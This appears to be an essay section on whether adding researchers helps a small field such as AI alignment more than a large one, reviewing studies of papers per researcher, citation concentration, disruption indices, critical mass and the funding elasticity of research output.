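The rule that multiplies scale, tractability and neglectedness can use a fixed tractability for each problem only if progress rises with the logarithm of the inputs. *Concave and convex altruism* derives the rule from that assumption and includes the caveat that "it's neat in large part because we decided to make it neat". If progress follows another curve, the value of the next unit of input is not inversely proportional to the inputs already there.

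Some effective altruists have raised a deeper objection to using neglectedness as a guide, which holds even if returns are logarithmic. Diminishing returns make neglectedness a good guide only if resources are spread more or less at random, and usually somebody has chosen where to put them. If one cause were a hundred times as important as another, well-informed funders with the same values would give the first $100 million and the second $1 million, because at that point the next dollar would do equal good in both. An outsider who saw only the budgets and assumed that the causes were about equally important would wrongly conclude that the second offered a hundred times more good per dollar. Causes that receive no money may even be the worst ones to fund.

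Real funders are less well informed and less united than the objection assumes, so neglectedness is still some evidence that an extra person could do a lot of good. That evidence is weaker when other people know more and share more of one's goals. The objection suggests looking for causes that are small for reasons unrelated to how much good an extra person could do, for example because the people who control the money don't care about the outcome.

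Defenders of the rule reply that returns diminish because of how problems are structured, no matter who chooses among them, and that very cheap opportunities can't be plentiful. Somebody may find a way to save a life for $100, but a trillion dollars spent at that price would save ten billion lives, more than there are people. They add that philanthropy has had some of its greatest successes in research. Defenders have thus answered the suggestion that returns might increase without limit, but not the point about selection, since a small field may be small because informed people looked at it and went elsewhere.

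The selection argument concerns the elasticity λ, since the factor of 1/R is arithmetic. If alignment were small because competent researchers had tried it and found that extra effort achieved nothing, its size would be evidence that λ is near zero. But most of the difference in size arises because companies hire capabilities researchers to build systems that earn money, which is very weak evidence of how much an extra person could do for alignment. Stronger evidence of a low elasticity would come from researchers who care about safety and have considered working on it, but chose something else because they saw no way to make progress. The rapid growth in safety papers suggests that this view is becoming less common, at least in universities.

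## Comparing scientific fields of different sizes

Databases record who publishes in hundreds of scientific fields of all sizes, how much they write and who cites their work. Comparing these fields is useful because nobody can rerun the history of AI alignment or capabilities research with a different number of researchers. If extra researchers achieve far less in large fields, or little in fields below some minimum size, the comparisons should show signs of it.

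### Papers per researcher

Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, followed six fields from their beginnings. For each year they counted a field's new publications and the authors who were new to it, and found that a simple rule fits all six:

new publications = C · (new authors)^α

C is a constant. An exponent α above 1 means increasing returns, and one below 1 means decreasing returns.

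| Field | α | Papers when new authors double | Returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing (from the mid-1990s) | 1.37 | 2.6 times as many | increasing |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | 2.5 times | increasing |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | 2.4 times | increasing |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | 2.2 times | increasing |
| H5N1 influenza (bird flu) | 0.87 | 1.8 times | decreasing |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.78 | 1.7 times | decreasing |

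Quantum computing had an exponent of 1.00 until about a thousand new authors were joining each year. The exponent then rose, around the time new algorithms and experiments showed what a quantum computer could do better than an ordinary one. Carbon nanotubes and quantum computing had higher exponents than theoretical physics, even though a new theorist needs hardly any equipment. Bettencourt and colleagues suspect this is because the two fields attracted intense funding.

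They interpret an exponent above 1 as a sign that a field is opening up, and one below 1 as typical of a dying subject. The second interpretation does not fit bird flu research, which was young, growing fast and nowhere near saturation. Longer author lists may better explain its low exponent. If papers in a biomedical field acquire more authors as the field grows, new authors will outnumber new papers even if everyone remains equally productive. Funding, equipment and publishing habits all changed while these fields grew, so α is not the researcher elasticity λ, which describes what happens when only the number of researchers changes.

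*Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2017) compared subfields within a discipline instead of following each one through time. The data covered 851 subfields of physics, 767 of mathematics and 129 of economics, with about 1.3 million papers from roughly four decades. When each author was counted once, the exponent relating papers to authors was 1.036 for physics, 1.074 for mathematics and 1.010 for economics. A mathematical subfield with ten times as many authors therefore has nearly twelve times as many papers. The increasing returns disappeared when authors were counted once for every paper they appeared on, with the exponents falling to 0.877, 0.962 and 0.947.

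The result reverses because the two counts measure different things. The number of author appearances equals the number of papers multiplied by the average number of authors per paper. Papers per appearance is therefore one divided by the average team size, so an exponent below 1 means only that larger subfields have larger teams. Papers per person also depends on how many papers each person appears on. In mathematics, the two exponents imply that when a subfield has ten times as many people, each person appears on about 31 percent more papers and each paper has about 10 percent more authors, so papers per person rise by about 19 percent. Neither count measures how much work went into each paper, and people who join more teams may contribute less to each.

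Small errors could produce exponents this close to 1. Dong and colleagues treated people with the same surname and initials as one person. Different people share a name more often in a large subfield, so its authors look more productive than they are. When Dong and colleagues checked a set of matches in one physics subfield, 9 percent combined different people. That error is about as large as the whole effect in physics, where a tenfold larger subfield has 9 percent more papers per person. The physics figures also depend on experiments with huge teams, such as those at particle colliders. Without papers by more than ten authors, the exponents are 1.091 for people and 0.980 for appearances. Fitting single years instead of accumulated totals gave lower exponents, for reasons Dong and colleagues could not identify.

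The number of papers seems to rise roughly in proportion to the number of researchers. If the exponents for unique authors held between a field of 1,000 researchers and one of 50,000, the average researcher in the large field would write between 4 and 34 percent more papers than one in the small field. A newcomer would add nearly the same number of papers in either field, but the proportional speed-up would be about fifty times larger in the small one. The exponents would have to differ fiftyfold between the fields to cancel alignment's advantage, and all those in the two studies lie between 0.78 and 1.37, less than a factor of two apart.

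### New ideas in large fields

A field can publish in proportion to its size and still advance more slowly, if the extra papers add little or nobody notices the good ones. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that large fields slow down in this way for two reasons. First, overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new work by relating it to papers they already know, which pushes authors to stay close to those papers. Second, new ideas interfere with one another, much like avalanches on a sandpile. A single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but if grains fall too quickly, they cause many small slides that disrupt each other, and none spreads far.

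Chu and Evans tested these ideas on 90 million papers published from 1960 to 2014 in 241 subjects, with 1.8 billion citations. They defined a subject's size as the number of papers published in it in a year.

They first measured how unequally papers share citations, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all papers receive the same number and 1 if one paper receives them all. The coefficient reaches about 0.5 in the largest subjects. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 percent of papers received 8.6 percent of its citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent received 16.7 percent, while the share of the least-cited half fell from 43.7 percent to just over 20 percent.

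The most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in large subjects. Chu and Evans ranked each subject's fifty most-cited papers every year and correlated each ranking with the next year's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the order stayed the same. The predicted correlation is 0.25 in a subject with 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 in one with 100,000. In very large subjects, the most-cited papers receive as many citations each year as the year before, while papers just outside the top 1 percent receive about 17 percent fewer each year.

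A new paper's chance of ever entering the most-cited 0.1 percent of its field also falls as the field grows. This happens because older papers keep their places at the top. Size alone would not cause it, since a larger field has proportionally more places in its top 0.1 percent. Among papers published in 1980 that reached the top, the median time to get there was nine years in a field of 1,000 papers and less than one year in a field of 100,000. Chu and Evans take this to mean that papers in large fields are noticed either at once or hardly at all, rather than gaining recognition gradually as readers find them through other papers' references.

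The last measure, the disruption index, is meant to separate papers that replace earlier work from papers that build on it. It sorts later papers into three groups: i papers cite the paper in question but none of its references, j papers cite both, and k papers cite only the references. The index is

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

A paper's disruption score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means that most later papers that cite the paper don't cite the earlier work it references.

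| Papers a year in the subject | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with a positive disruption score | 49% | 27% | 13% |
| Papers in the top 5 percent of disruption scores | 8.8% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Number of papers in that top 5 percent | 88 | 360 | 600 |

The last row, calculated from the row above, shows that large subjects publish more highly disruptive papers than small ones, even though these make up a much smaller share of their output. Subjects with a hundred times as many papers have nearly seven times as many highly disruptive ones. If the number of highly disruptive papers measured progress, and papers rose in proportion to researchers, the elasticity of progress with respect to researchers would be about 0.6 between 1,000 and 10,000 papers and 0.2 between 10,000 and 100,000. Growth over the first range adds about one highly disruptive paper for every 33 extra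 papers, compared with about one for every 375 over the second. On these figures, adding researchers helps a small field much more than a large one, in absolute terms as well as proportionally.

### Age, and the trouble with disruption scores

Large fields are usually old, and an old field may have a stable list of classics because it found good ones. Causation may even run in the opposite direction, if a field explores several directions until it finds a fruitful set of ideas, which then attracts more researchers. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, admit that they cannot rule this out directly. When they controlled for the calendar year and fixed differences between subjects, a tenfold increase in size added 0.09 to the correlation between successive top-fifty lists, about as much as fifteen years of ageing. The correlations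 in the main article, 0.25 and 0.74, imply a rise of about 0.25 for each tenfold increase. Size alone may therefore account for little more than a third of the apparent effect on turnover.

The supplement gives two reasons to think that size matters. Biochemistry's output was only weakly correlated with the year (0.32), yet the field shows the same patterns as subjects that grew steadily. In electrical engineering, when the field is ten times larger, a citation by the same author is about two percentage points more likely to go to one of the top 0.1 percent of papers. The size of the field when an author first published matters far less, which suggests that authors are responding to the current number of papers and not just repeating what they learned as students.

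Young fields also differ in who works in them. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, an analysis of 1.5 million preprints, found that small teams of early-career researchers from diverse backgrounds dominate the first stages of a field. If such teams are more likely to try something new, a young field will look more disruptive whatever its size. Alignment would then still have an advantage while it is young, but the advantage would fade with time even if no more researchers joined.

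Concentrated citations don't prove that good ideas are being lost. *Do "bad" citations have "good" effects?* (2023) simulated scientists who can read only 120 papers and cite only 40. As the literature grew from 200 papers to 800, the Gini coefficient of citations rose from 0.49 to 0.64, partly because reading and citing concentrated on the best work. But turnover among cited papers increased, the opposite of what Chu and Evans found. Limited reading time can therefore explain the inequality in Chu and Evans's data, but in this simulation it did not keep the same papers at the top.

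The most-cited papers may also be less important than they look. Physics Today's *It's all too much* raises the possibility that they merely describe useful methods, which more people cite as science grows. The most-cited paper of all, from 1951, describes a way to measure protein. The objection fails at least for physics, since the most-cited papers in *Applied Physics Letters* are not about methods. It is stronger in molecular biology, where Chu and Evans note that one paper, also on measuring protein, has been the most cited every year since 1982. They also note that hardly anyone would call the field stagnant.

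The disruption results face a more technical problem. *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023) points out that the index's denominator can grow without limit while its numerator can't. Suppose 30 later papers cite a paper but not its references, 10 cite both, and 160 cite only the references. The paper's score is 20/200, or 0.1. If a larger literature with longer reference lists raises the last number to 1,960, the score drops to 0.01, although the paper is no less original. That would put it below Chu and Evans's cut-off for the top 5 percent, which is 0.0256. *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation and is confounded by shifts* (2024) adds that most scores are so close together that a small change moves a paper far up or down the ranking.

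This kind of inflation cannot turn a positive score into a negative one, because k appears only in the denominator. The fall in the share of papers with positive scores, from 49 to 13 percent, is therefore better evidence than the fall in highly disruptive papers. Longer reference lists can still affect it, though, because authors who cite more papers are more likely to cite a new paper together with one of its references, which lowers the numerator as well.

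Incomplete records can distort the index too. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) found that the reported decline in the disruptiveness of papers over the decades disappears once such records are removed. The same error would exaggerate the difference between small and large subjects if small ones have more incomplete records. In contrast, *A Mathematical Framework for Citation Disruption* (2023) applied several alternative measures to physics papers from 1950 to 2010 and found that nearly all the measures declined. But these measures use the same citation network and may share some of its biases.

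The elasticities of 0.6 and 0.2 are therefore probably too low, and the absolute advantage they imply for the small field is probably too large. There is stronger evidence that large fields have lower turnover, but whether this slows progress depends on how much a stable list of classics holds researchers back.

It is also unclear which field alignment researchers belong to for this purpose. Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in the data, and most alignment papers would be filed under it. In Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021), the economist Joshua Graff Zivin noted that fields overlap and are hard to define. If alignment researchers mostly read one another, their papers compete for attention in a small field, but if they submit to the big machine-learning conferences hoping to reach engineers at the leading companies, their papers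 compete with everyone else's in a large one.

### Crowding

Duplicated work is unusually easy to see in structural biology because researchers deposit the three-dimensional protein shapes they work out in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records dates and objective measures of quality. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th.

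The high-potential proteins were 4 percentage points, or 60 percent, more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Researchers finished their structures more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. To test whether important proteins are just harder to work on, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups whose mission is to fill gaps in the archive and who care less about publishing first. If difficulty were the cause, the quality of these groups' work on high-potential proteins should have dropped just as much, but it dropped less. In a survey experiment covering several sciences, researchers also said they would work faster and check less if they believed a project was very competitive.

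Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by running a new experiment, at a cost of about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that improving rushed structures has cost a total of $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971. Much of the extra researchers' time therefore went into repeating earlier work, although the first result came out sooner.

These races form around particular problems, so it matters whether AI research has broadened as it has grown. *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020) measured how evenly papers were spread over topics and how far apart those topics were. On two of its three measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. The third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off earlier, except with one choice of settings, where it rose and then dropped in 2020.

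At first, the range of topics in AI research widened as the field grew, which would have limited crowding. After 2017 the field kept growing but topic diversity stayed flat, so the average topic probably became more crowded. The data end before language models came to dominate the field, so we can't tell from them whether crowding in capabilities research is worse today. It may well be, since the field's output has grown several times over since then.

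### What papers and citations can measure

A count of papers shows whether people who join a field finish projects that reviewers accept, but not whether anyone needs those papers. The count is still somewhat useful for the question about alignment, because the proportional claim fails there only if newcomers achieve almost nothing. If newcomers could not find supervisors, computers or tractable questions, papers per person should collapse as a field grows. This did not happen in any of the fields that Bettencourt and colleagues or Dong and colleagues examined.

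Paper counts also include duplicated results. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that structural biologists whose rivals beat them to a result were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. So even if the number of papers grows almost in proportion to the number of researchers (an exponent near 1), progress may grow considerably more slowly. The gap is likely to be widest where many people pursue the same results.

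Citations give some indication of a work's importance, but they also depend on how many researchers there are to cite it. Dong and colleagues found that total citations grow as the number of authors raised to a power of 1.09 to 1.16. In a field fifty times as large, the average author would therefore receive roughly 40 to 85 percent more citations, even if the work were no better. Citations may also become a worse guide to quality as a field grows. In the simulation of scientists with limited reading time, the correlation between citations and quality fell from 0.95 to 0.74 when the literature quadrupled. Even within one discipline, citation measures are a poor substitute for expert judgement. In *Academic research groups*, Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015) compared two such measures with the verdicts of British review panels and concluded that neither could replace the panels.

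Both AI fields also produce much work that no database of papers includes, such as companies' secret methods and alignment organisations' blog posts. Even a complete count would not measure readiness. A hundred papers on interpretability might bring dependable alignment much closer or turn out to be irrelevant to the systems that eventually matter, and the count would be the same in either case.

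### Tests of critical mass

Most of the evidence on critical mass concerns university groups. *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (Kenna and Berche, 2010) uses the British government's 2008 assessment, in which expert panels graded the research of every group that a university submitted. Using these grades avoids the problems of counting papers and citations.

Kenna and Berche assume that researchers benefit from talking to colleagues. A group of N people contains N(N−1)/2 pairs, so its total strength includes a term in N², and its quality per person rises steadily with N. But nobody can keep up with an unlimited number of colleagues, so above a size N_c the group splits into subgroups, and quality per person rises slowly or not at all. In their model, an extra person adds most to the whole discipline by joining a group just below N_c. Joining any group larger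 than N_c/2 adds more than joining a very large one, and they call N_c/2 the critical mass.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group of N people has a strength of 10N + N² up to a critical mass of N_c = 12, and 22N above that. A newcomer adds 17 units to a group of three, 31 to a group of ten and 22 to a group of fifty. The newcomer therefore adds substantial strength even to the group of three, which is below critical mass.

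Kenna and Berche estimate a critical mass of two or fewer researchers for pure mathematics, about 6 for applied mathematics, 13 for physics and 20 for medical sciences. For computer science, three estimates fit almost equally well, at about 6, 16 and 25, perhaps because the field combines several disciplines with different ways of working. Good departments also attract more staff, which would produce part of the link between size and quality. Kenna and Berche reply that this alone would not make quality level off at a particular size. That is a reasonable argument about the breakpoint, but it doesn't show how much of the rise in quality below it comes from collaboration.

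Each group in this model corresponds to a single organisation, and a field can grow by adding more of them. The organisations on McAleese's list have about nine technical researchers each. That is above the lowest estimate for computer science and below the other two, so many alignment organisations may be too small to get the most from an extra person. But the penalty for being small is mild. Berche and colleagues, writing five years after the original model, insist that good research is possible in groups of any size and call the transition at critical mass "barely noticeable". They add that earlier citation-based studies had found no critical mass.

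Servedio, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) also looked for a threshold, in how regions attract scientists, and found none. *Scale-free growth in regional scientific capacity building explains long-term scientific dominance* traced where scientists in semiconductors, embryonic stem cells and internet research first published or moved to. A region with twice as many scientists in a field attracted about 1.7 to 1.8 times as many newcomers, and this held from the first few scientists onwards. Regions that started early tended to stay ahead, although Chinese regions entered semiconductor research late and overtook them with heavy public investment. The study does not measure the quality of what the scientists publish, so it tests only one meaning of critical mass.

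*Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (Bettencourt and Kaiser, 2015) provides the closest thing to a size threshold for whole fields. Early in a field's history, its authors form separate clusters. Later, chains of co-authorship link most of them into a single network, which Bettencourt and Kaiser take as the sign that the topic has become a real field with shared questions and methods. This happened at 18 authors in bird flu research, 114 in cosmological inflation, 171 in quantum computing, 915 in string theory, 1,460 in nanotechnology and 6,285 in sustainability science. A field of 1,000 alignment researchers would be larger than seven of the nine fields they studied were at that point. The two exceptions, nanotechnology and sustainability science, were broad mixtures of disciplines.

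Quantum computing did not become more productive as soon as its authors formed a connected network. Its papers rose only in proportion to new authors until about a thousand were arriving each year, long after the network had formed at 171 authors. Bettencourt and colleagues attribute the later change to technical breakthroughs, which also gave many more people a reason to enter the field.

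## How output responds to funding

Fields differ in headcount, equipment, publishing habits and funding, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Studies of research funding measure how output changes when funding rises or falls. The funding elasticity is the percentage change in research output when funding rises by one percent.

Funding is a reasonable proxy for the number of people working in a field because it mostly pays for staff. Sattari, Bae and colleagues (2022), in *The ripple effects of funding on researchers and output*, linked the payrolls of American medical research projects to the papers their staff wrote. In an average laboratory, 68 percent of direct spending went to staff, as did three-quarters of the extra direct spending when funding rose by $100,000.

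### Why a simple correlation misleads

The usual method plots the logarithm of output against the logarithm of funding and fits a straight line:

ln Q = ln a + b · ln F

In the equation log Q = a + b log F, Q is output, F is funding, a is a constant, and the slope b is the elasticity of output with respect to funding. If b is 1, twice the funding goes with twice as many papers, and if b is below 1, returns are diminishing.

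The slope may be a poor measure of what money achieves. Suppose one chemist publishes ten papers a year and another publishes five, whatever grants they hold. If a funder notices this and gives the first $200,000 and the second $100,000, the fitted elasticity is exactly 1, although the money had no effect on output.

Medical research has a similar pattern. When Sattari and colleagues did not control for fixed differences between laboratories, a laboratory's publications correlated strongly with the funding it received in later years but only weakly with the funding it had received before. Later funding cannot produce earlier papers, so much of the correlation must come from funders choosing laboratories that already publish a lot.

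Economists have several ways around this. They can compare each laboratory with itself over time, which removes permanent differences in ability but not the effect of a promising new idea that attracts both grants and papers. They can look for an "instrument", something that changes funding but has no other connection with the quality of the research. Rosenbloom, Ginther and colleagues (2015) describe two examples in *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*. Payne and Siow used whether a university had alumni on the congressional committees that allocate money, and Whalley and Hicks used changes in the value of university endowments. Economists can also compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly lost.

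Inaccurate funding records cause the opposite error. If a university's accountants record some of the chemistry department's money under physics, the departments seem to differ in funding when they don't, which makes the effect of funding on output look too small. A raw correlation can therefore overstate or understate that effect, and it isn't always clear which.

### Countries and universities

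AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, has collected eight studies of research efficiency in countries and universities. Most of them use data envelopment analysis, which doesn't require a formula relating inputs to output. It compares each country or university with those that produce the most output for their inputs. Suppose three universities with 10, 20 and 40 researchers publish 10, 40 and 60 papers a year. The middle one publishes 2 papers per researcher, compared with 1 at the small one and 1.5 at the large one. By this method, the middle university is the right size, the small one has increasing returns to scale, and the large one has decreasing returns.

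The method cannot show whether the middle university is the right size or just had a good year. It always rates at least one unit in the sample as fully efficient, and an error in that unit's figures changes the ratings of others. Results also depend on which inputs and outputs the analyst chooses, and their statistical significance is difficult to test. AI Impacts' *Returns to scale in research* adds that research may not have the kind of optimal size the method is meant to find.

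Both studies of countries in the review found increasing returns. One found them in research and development as a whole in more than two-thirds of countries. The other, which covered only economics, found them in every country except the United States. The United States may be an exception only because it was the standard against which the other countries were measured, not because returns stop increasing once a research community is large enough.

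The results for universities are mixed. Of the two studies of research alone, one found constant returns in British economics departments, and the other found increasing, constant or decreasing returns in Dutch universities, depending on the university's specialism. The four studies that included teaching also had conflicting results. A later review, *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research*, also reports mixed results. In one sample of 52 American universities, 36 would have gained from being larger and 16 from being smaller.

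AI Impacts suggests that institutions may have a best size while countries do not. A large university can suffer from bureaucracy, but a country can add another university. If that is right, a research field can keep growing without much loss of efficiency by adding organisations instead of enlarging existing ones. The evidence for this is limited, though, and the researcher elasticity could be low even with constant returns to scale.

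*Scientific Competition between Countries* (Courtioux, Métivier and Rebérioux, 2019) reports that Crespi and Geuna estimated an elasticity directly, using data on 14 rich countries from 1981 to 2002. When a country spent 10 percent more on university research, it published only about 4.6 percent more papers, an elasticity of 0.47. Crespi and Geuna then included spending by partner countries, those whose scientists often wrote papers with the country's own scientists. The elasticities for a country's own spending and its partners' spending added up to about 1, so if all the countries had spent 10 percent more, each would have published about 10 percent more. This suggests that much of the return to one country's spending shows up in its partners' output.

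Courtioux and colleagues also show that a country can greatly increase its research funding and still produce a smaller share of the world's publications. The United States raised public funding for research by 150 percent between 1996 and 2015, yet its share of publications fell from 35 percent to 22 percent, while China's rose from 3 percent to 18 percent. They explain the change by each country's share of the world's public spending on basic research, without assuming that American scientists became less productive. By the same arithmetic, a field can grow and still lose share to one that grows faster.

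According to *How many people in the world do research and development?*, countries with a 1 percent higher density of researchers had 0.89 to 1 percent more patent applications, after adjusting for research spending and income. That is a researcher elasticity close to 1. But the estimate compares countries at a single point in time, and countries with many researchers probably have other advantages that the model leaves out.

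### Whole fields and single universities

In *Measuring Science*, the economists James Adams and Zvi Griliches (1996) examined why official figures showed spending on research at American universities rising much faster than the number of papers. When they replaced the official counts with newer data based on an expanding set of publications, the apparent sharp decline in returns disappeared. A count that leaves out new journals misses a growing share of papers, so output seems to stall while spending keeps rising.

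A companion paper, *Research Productivity in a System of Universities* (Adams and Griliches, 1996), looked at eight fields of science during the 1980s. It found that, at the level of whole fields, papers and citations grew at about the same rate as funding in every field except mathematics and agriculture, which deviated in opposite directions.

At single universities, returns were still diminishing in nearly every case, with an elasticity of about 0.5 for papers and 0.6 for citations. *The Growing Allocative Inefficiency of the U.S. Higher Education Sector* (Adams and Clemmons, 2006) also found diminishing returns to research within universities.

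Adams and Griliches give two explanations for the gap. The first is spillovers. A chemist in Ohio learns from work funded in California, so the national figures include benefits that the figures for Ohio leave out. The second is accounting error. Universities often assign money to the wrong field, and errors that cancel out nationally distort the figures for a single department. Adams and Griliches found some support for the second explanation when they counted scientists and engineers instead of dollars. The elasticity rose from 0.5 to 0.8 for papers and from 0.6 to 0.9 for citations, though it fell again once they allowed for fixed differences between departments.

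The figures of 0.8 and 0.9 are the closest estimates in this literature to a researcher elasticity, but departments with more scientists usually also have more money and equipment.

The whole-field result is weaker evidence than it looks, because anything else that changed during the 1980s could have raised or lowered the number of papers. An elasticity near 1 could be partly luck. Chemistry shows how far such trends can mislead. Rosenbloom and colleagues studied chemistry at 147 American universities from 1990 to 2009, when funding rose by nearly 70 percent and the number of papers by 168 percent. Comparing growth rates, as was done for the 1980s, would give an elasticity of about 1.9. Faculty numbers hardly changed, so extra professors cannot explain the rise in papers. Rosenbloom and colleagues suspect that computers and the internet raised output, or that chemists divided the same work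 into more papers.

An extra $1 million brought a university six or seven more papers, an elasticity of about 0.33 at average levels for the 2000s. This estimate compares each university with itself and removes the trend common to all of them. With instruments, chiefly the same university's funding for mathematics and physics and its student enrolment, the estimate for federal money rose to 19 papers per $1 million, an elasticity of about 0.63.

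A correction for selection would normally lower the estimate. The increase could mean that errors in the funding records had hidden part of the effect, as Adams and Griliches would expect, or that the instruments are flawed. For example, a university that is expanding overall may win more physics grants, admit more students and publish more chemistry papers without the chemistry funding causing those papers. The estimate drops to between five and nine papers when research-intensive universities and the others are analysed separately, so most of the larger effect comes from differences between the two groups. The lower estimate seems safer because it does not depend on those differences.

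### Grants and individual researchers

The most careful test of how a single grant affects output uses applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Reviewers score each proposal, and the NIH funds those that score well enough. Jacob and Lefgren used 54,741 applications from 1980 to 2000 to compare applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff, whose proposals were about equally good. Rosenbloom and colleagues report that, in this study, winning a grant led to about one extra paper over the next five years, an increase of around 7 percent.

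That is very little for a large grant, but many of the rejected applicants found money elsewhere or won on a later attempt. The comparison therefore measures the value of one grant to people who have other chances at funding, not the value of having any funding at all. Researchers in a small field with few funders have fewer such chances, so a grant may matter more there.

The effect of funding also seems to depend on age. Courtioux and colleagues cite a study of American economists by Arora and Gambardella in which a grant had almost no effect on the output of senior professors, while the elasticity for young researchers was as high as 0.64. Funding newcomers may therefore raise output more than the averages suggest.

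Sattari and colleagues compared each laboratory with itself over time and found about 0.8 extra papers for each additional $100,000. The laboratory's head was not an author of most of these papers, so studies that count only the head's papers miss much of the effect. An average laboratory published 27 papers a year, so a 28 percent increase in its average spending ($100,000) came with only a 3 percent increase in papers, which implies an elasticity of roughly 0.1.

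*Publication Outcome of Public Funding in Science* (Mairesse, Pezzoni and colleagues, 2018) followed 240 lead researchers at a small, highly selective American university. It credited a paper to a grant if the grant had paid a student or postdoctoral researcher who helped write it, and it estimated the effect of funding using both fixed effects and instrumental variables. When a researcher's total funding rose by 10 percent, the number of papers rose by about 3.3 percent, but the average impact factor of the journals fell by about 1.1 percent. The number of papers weighted by impact factor therefore rose by only about 2.2 percent. For the same total funding, researchers with more grants published more papers, but in less prominent journals.

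Two Canadian studies do not correct for selection. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) found elasticities of 0.40 in animal biology, 0.84 in chemistry and 0.39 in ecology and evolution. Funding explained at most 28 percent of the variation between researchers, and those whose grants grew did not, on average, publish more afterwards.

Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, studied 12,720 researchers in Quebec. The elasticity of papers with respect to funding was 0.25 in health, 0.32 in natural sciences and engineering, and 0.19 in social sciences. When they removed outliers, only 60 of 3,142 people in natural sciences and engineering, the figure for that area rose to 0.92. The outliers included the twenty best-funded researchers in each area, many of them deans and heads of department who may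 have put their names on applications while others did the work. Because removing 2 percent of the sample nearly tripled the estimate, these elasticities are a poor basis for fine comparisons between disciplines.

| Study | Unit | Elasticity of papers | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams and Griliches | Whole fields | about 1 | growth rates |
| Adams and Griliches | Fields within universities | 0.5 | regression |
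| Rosenbloom and colleagues | University chemistry | 0.33; 0.63 for federal money | fixed effects; instruments |
| Mairesse and colleagues | Lead researchers | 0.33 | fixed effects and instruments |
| Sattari and colleagues | Laboratories | about 0.1 | fixed effects |
| Fortin and Currie | Individuals | 0.39 to 0.84 | correlation |
| Mongeon and colleagues | Individuals | 0.19 to 0.32; 0.40 to 0.92 without outliers | correlation |

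Studies elsewhere also usually find diminishing returns to larger grants. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 24 of which measured the link between grant size and performance. Most of the 24 found that returns flattened or diminished above some threshold, which varied by field and country. Nearly half of the 92 papers covered medicine, and more than half concerned the United States or Canada.

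### More money or more people

Grant studies vary the money each researcher has. Recruitment changes the number of researchers, and the two can have very different effects. Suppose N researchers share a budget F equally, and each produces a · (F/N)^b. Their total output is

N · a · (F/N)^b = a · F^b · N^(1−b)

If b is 0.4, giving the same people 10 percent more money raises output by 3.9 percent. Adding 10 percent more people on the same budget raises it by 5.9 percent, and doing both raises it by 10 percent. Low returns to larger grants therefore suggest higher returns to adding researchers. Fortin and Currie similarly estimate that two researchers with average grants produce 20 percent more highly cited papers than one researcher with a grant twice the average.

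In this simple model, the researcher elasticity λ is 1 − b, before any loss from duplicated work. If b is close to 1, output is limited almost entirely by money, and adding researchers on a fixed budget achieves almost nothing. If b is 0.4 in capabilities, λ is 0.6. Alignment would then lose its fiftyfold advantage only if its own λ were as low as 0.012, which requires b to be about 0.99.

Some estimates suggest that output rises almost in proportion to funding. When Fortin and Currie left out the smallest grants, the slopes were 0.98 in animal biology and 1.12 in chemistry, neither statistically distinguishable from 1. Selection probably inflates both. But output could rise in proportion to funding for an alignment team that cannot afford the computing for its experiments. Hiring another person would not help such a team much unless the funder paid for the newcomer's computing as well as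 their salary.

The model also assumes that all researchers are equally able, but their abilities differ widely. Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties, and used the answers to infer how productive the professors believed they were. By this measure, a researcher at the 90th percentile of a major field was about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th. Bertolotti and colleagues treat this as an upper bound, since errors in the answers would exaggerate the spread. Even if the spread were much smaller, the absolute gain would depend heavily on which hundred newcomers were chosen.

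### Do small fields respond more?

No published study appears to estimate the funding elasticity separately for small and large fields. Existing studies compare different levels of funding within a field, a university or a laboratory. They show that returns often diminish there, but this does not establish that a small field would gain more than a large one from an extra dollar.

As with extra researchers, diminishing returns imply that an extra dollar adds more output in the small field only if the two fields are otherwise equally productive. If the elasticity of output to funding is 0.5 and the large field's budget is fifty times the small field's, an extra dollar adds about seven times as much output in the small field. That advantage disappears if better tools and supervision make the large field ten times as productive on any given budget.

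Differences of that size may well exist. Rosenbloom and colleagues report that Payne and Siow found about ten extra papers per $1 million across all university disciplines, while Popp found only one or two in alternative energy technologies. The methods differ, so the gap is only a rough guide. Popp also found no sign of diminishing returns in the number of papers, and found that papers could take up to ten years to appear after funding. With a delay that long, money spent on alignment now would do little to help us prepare if dangerous AI were five years away.

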